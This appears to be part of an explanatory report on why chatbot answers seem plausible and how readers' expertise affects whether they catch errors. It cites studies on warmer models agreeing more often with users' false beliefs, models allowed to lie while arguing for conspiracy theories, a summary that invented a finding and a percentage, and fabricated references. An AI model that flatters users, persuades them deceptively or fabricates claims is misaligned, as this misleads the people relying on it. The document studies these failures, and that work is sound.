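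A model's friendliness can be a sign that its answers are less reliable. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Readers find answers that agree with their beliefs plausible, so this training made some false answers both more common and more plausible.

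#### Does the truth have an advantage?

Having time to discuss an answer may not make readers more likely to favor the true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across four experiments, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated them as more informative when they argued for the conspiracy.

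Other results were more encouraging. People who heard the case against the theory were more likely to change their minds by a large amount, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But that instruction works best when the model has accurate information to give, and an obscure botanist's birthday, unlike a widely discussed conspiracy theory, may be missing from the training text.

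#### Evaluators and ordinary users

People asked to look for errors can also be misled. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several anonymised models over three rounds. They often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and well-written but wrong answers passed as credible. The researchers changed the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so it is hard to say how much of this shift came from tiredness, harder material or the new forms.

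Outside a study, people can look an answer up, but many don't. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers and others never did, depending on characteristics of the user. The tools can help those who use them, as Liao and Sundar also found, but a doubtful answer does not reliably prompt people to check.

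*When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which displaying a chatbot's confidence or sources affected first impressions of its answers, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Such displays therefore matter most to people who have no other way of judging the answer. These people may not interpret the displays as intended, since a survey of 1,000 people and a set of interviews found that people understand an AI system's "confidence" in many different ways. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display, so they do not trust every fluent answer equally.

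### What the reader's own knowledge adds

In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the summary claimed the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper and knew that it did not study memory and contained no such figure. The summary was well written and the precise percentage made it look checked, so a reader who did not know the paper would have had little reason to object.

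Whether a text seems to fit therefore depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make this point about the explanations that models give for their own decisions. Technical terms may convince a layperson that a diagnosis is sound, while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. They argue that researchers measuring plausibility should account for the judges' expertise.

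A specialist's approval is stronger evidence of truth than a novice's because fewer false answers look right to a specialist. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of true answers about Victorian botany look right to everyone, while 95% of false answers look right to a novice and 30% to a specialist. The likelihood ratio for looking right is then 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, for the novice and 0.99/0.30, or 3.3, for the specialist. If an answer has an 11% chance of being true, that chance stays at about 11% when the answer looks right to the novice and rises to 29% when it looks right to the specialist.

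A specialist is better than a novice at spotting a false answer only when the answer conflicts with something the specialist knows. Someone who knows that a botanist published her first paper in 1862 can reject 1870 as her year of birth. But that knowledge gives no reason to prefer 10 September to 11 September as her birthday, so the specialist can judge the day no better than a novice can.

Expertise helps most when the expert already knows the answer, as Illingworth did, but people rarely need to ask a chatbot about something they already know. Suppose an expert notices 70% of the false answers in her own field and 5% of those in other fields. If nine in ten of her questions are about other fields, and false answers are equally common in every field, she will notice only 11.5% of the false answers she receives. If they are more common in other fields, she will notice an even smaller share.

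Readers who lack expertise often look for other signs of reliability. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A neat list of references in a book, for example, suggests that the author has read about the subject, but a model can write such a list without having had access to the works. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time on health questions. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the papers did not exist.

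A novice can search for a cited paper to check whether it exists, without understanding the science. If it exists, the novice still has to judge whether it supports the answer, which may require the knowledge they lack.

Readers can also test a chatbot on a subject they know well before asking about one they don't. This will expose some unreliable chatbots, but a good track record on well-documented subjects is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure ones. For example, a chatbot that answers well about famous plants may still get an obscure botanist's birthday wrong.
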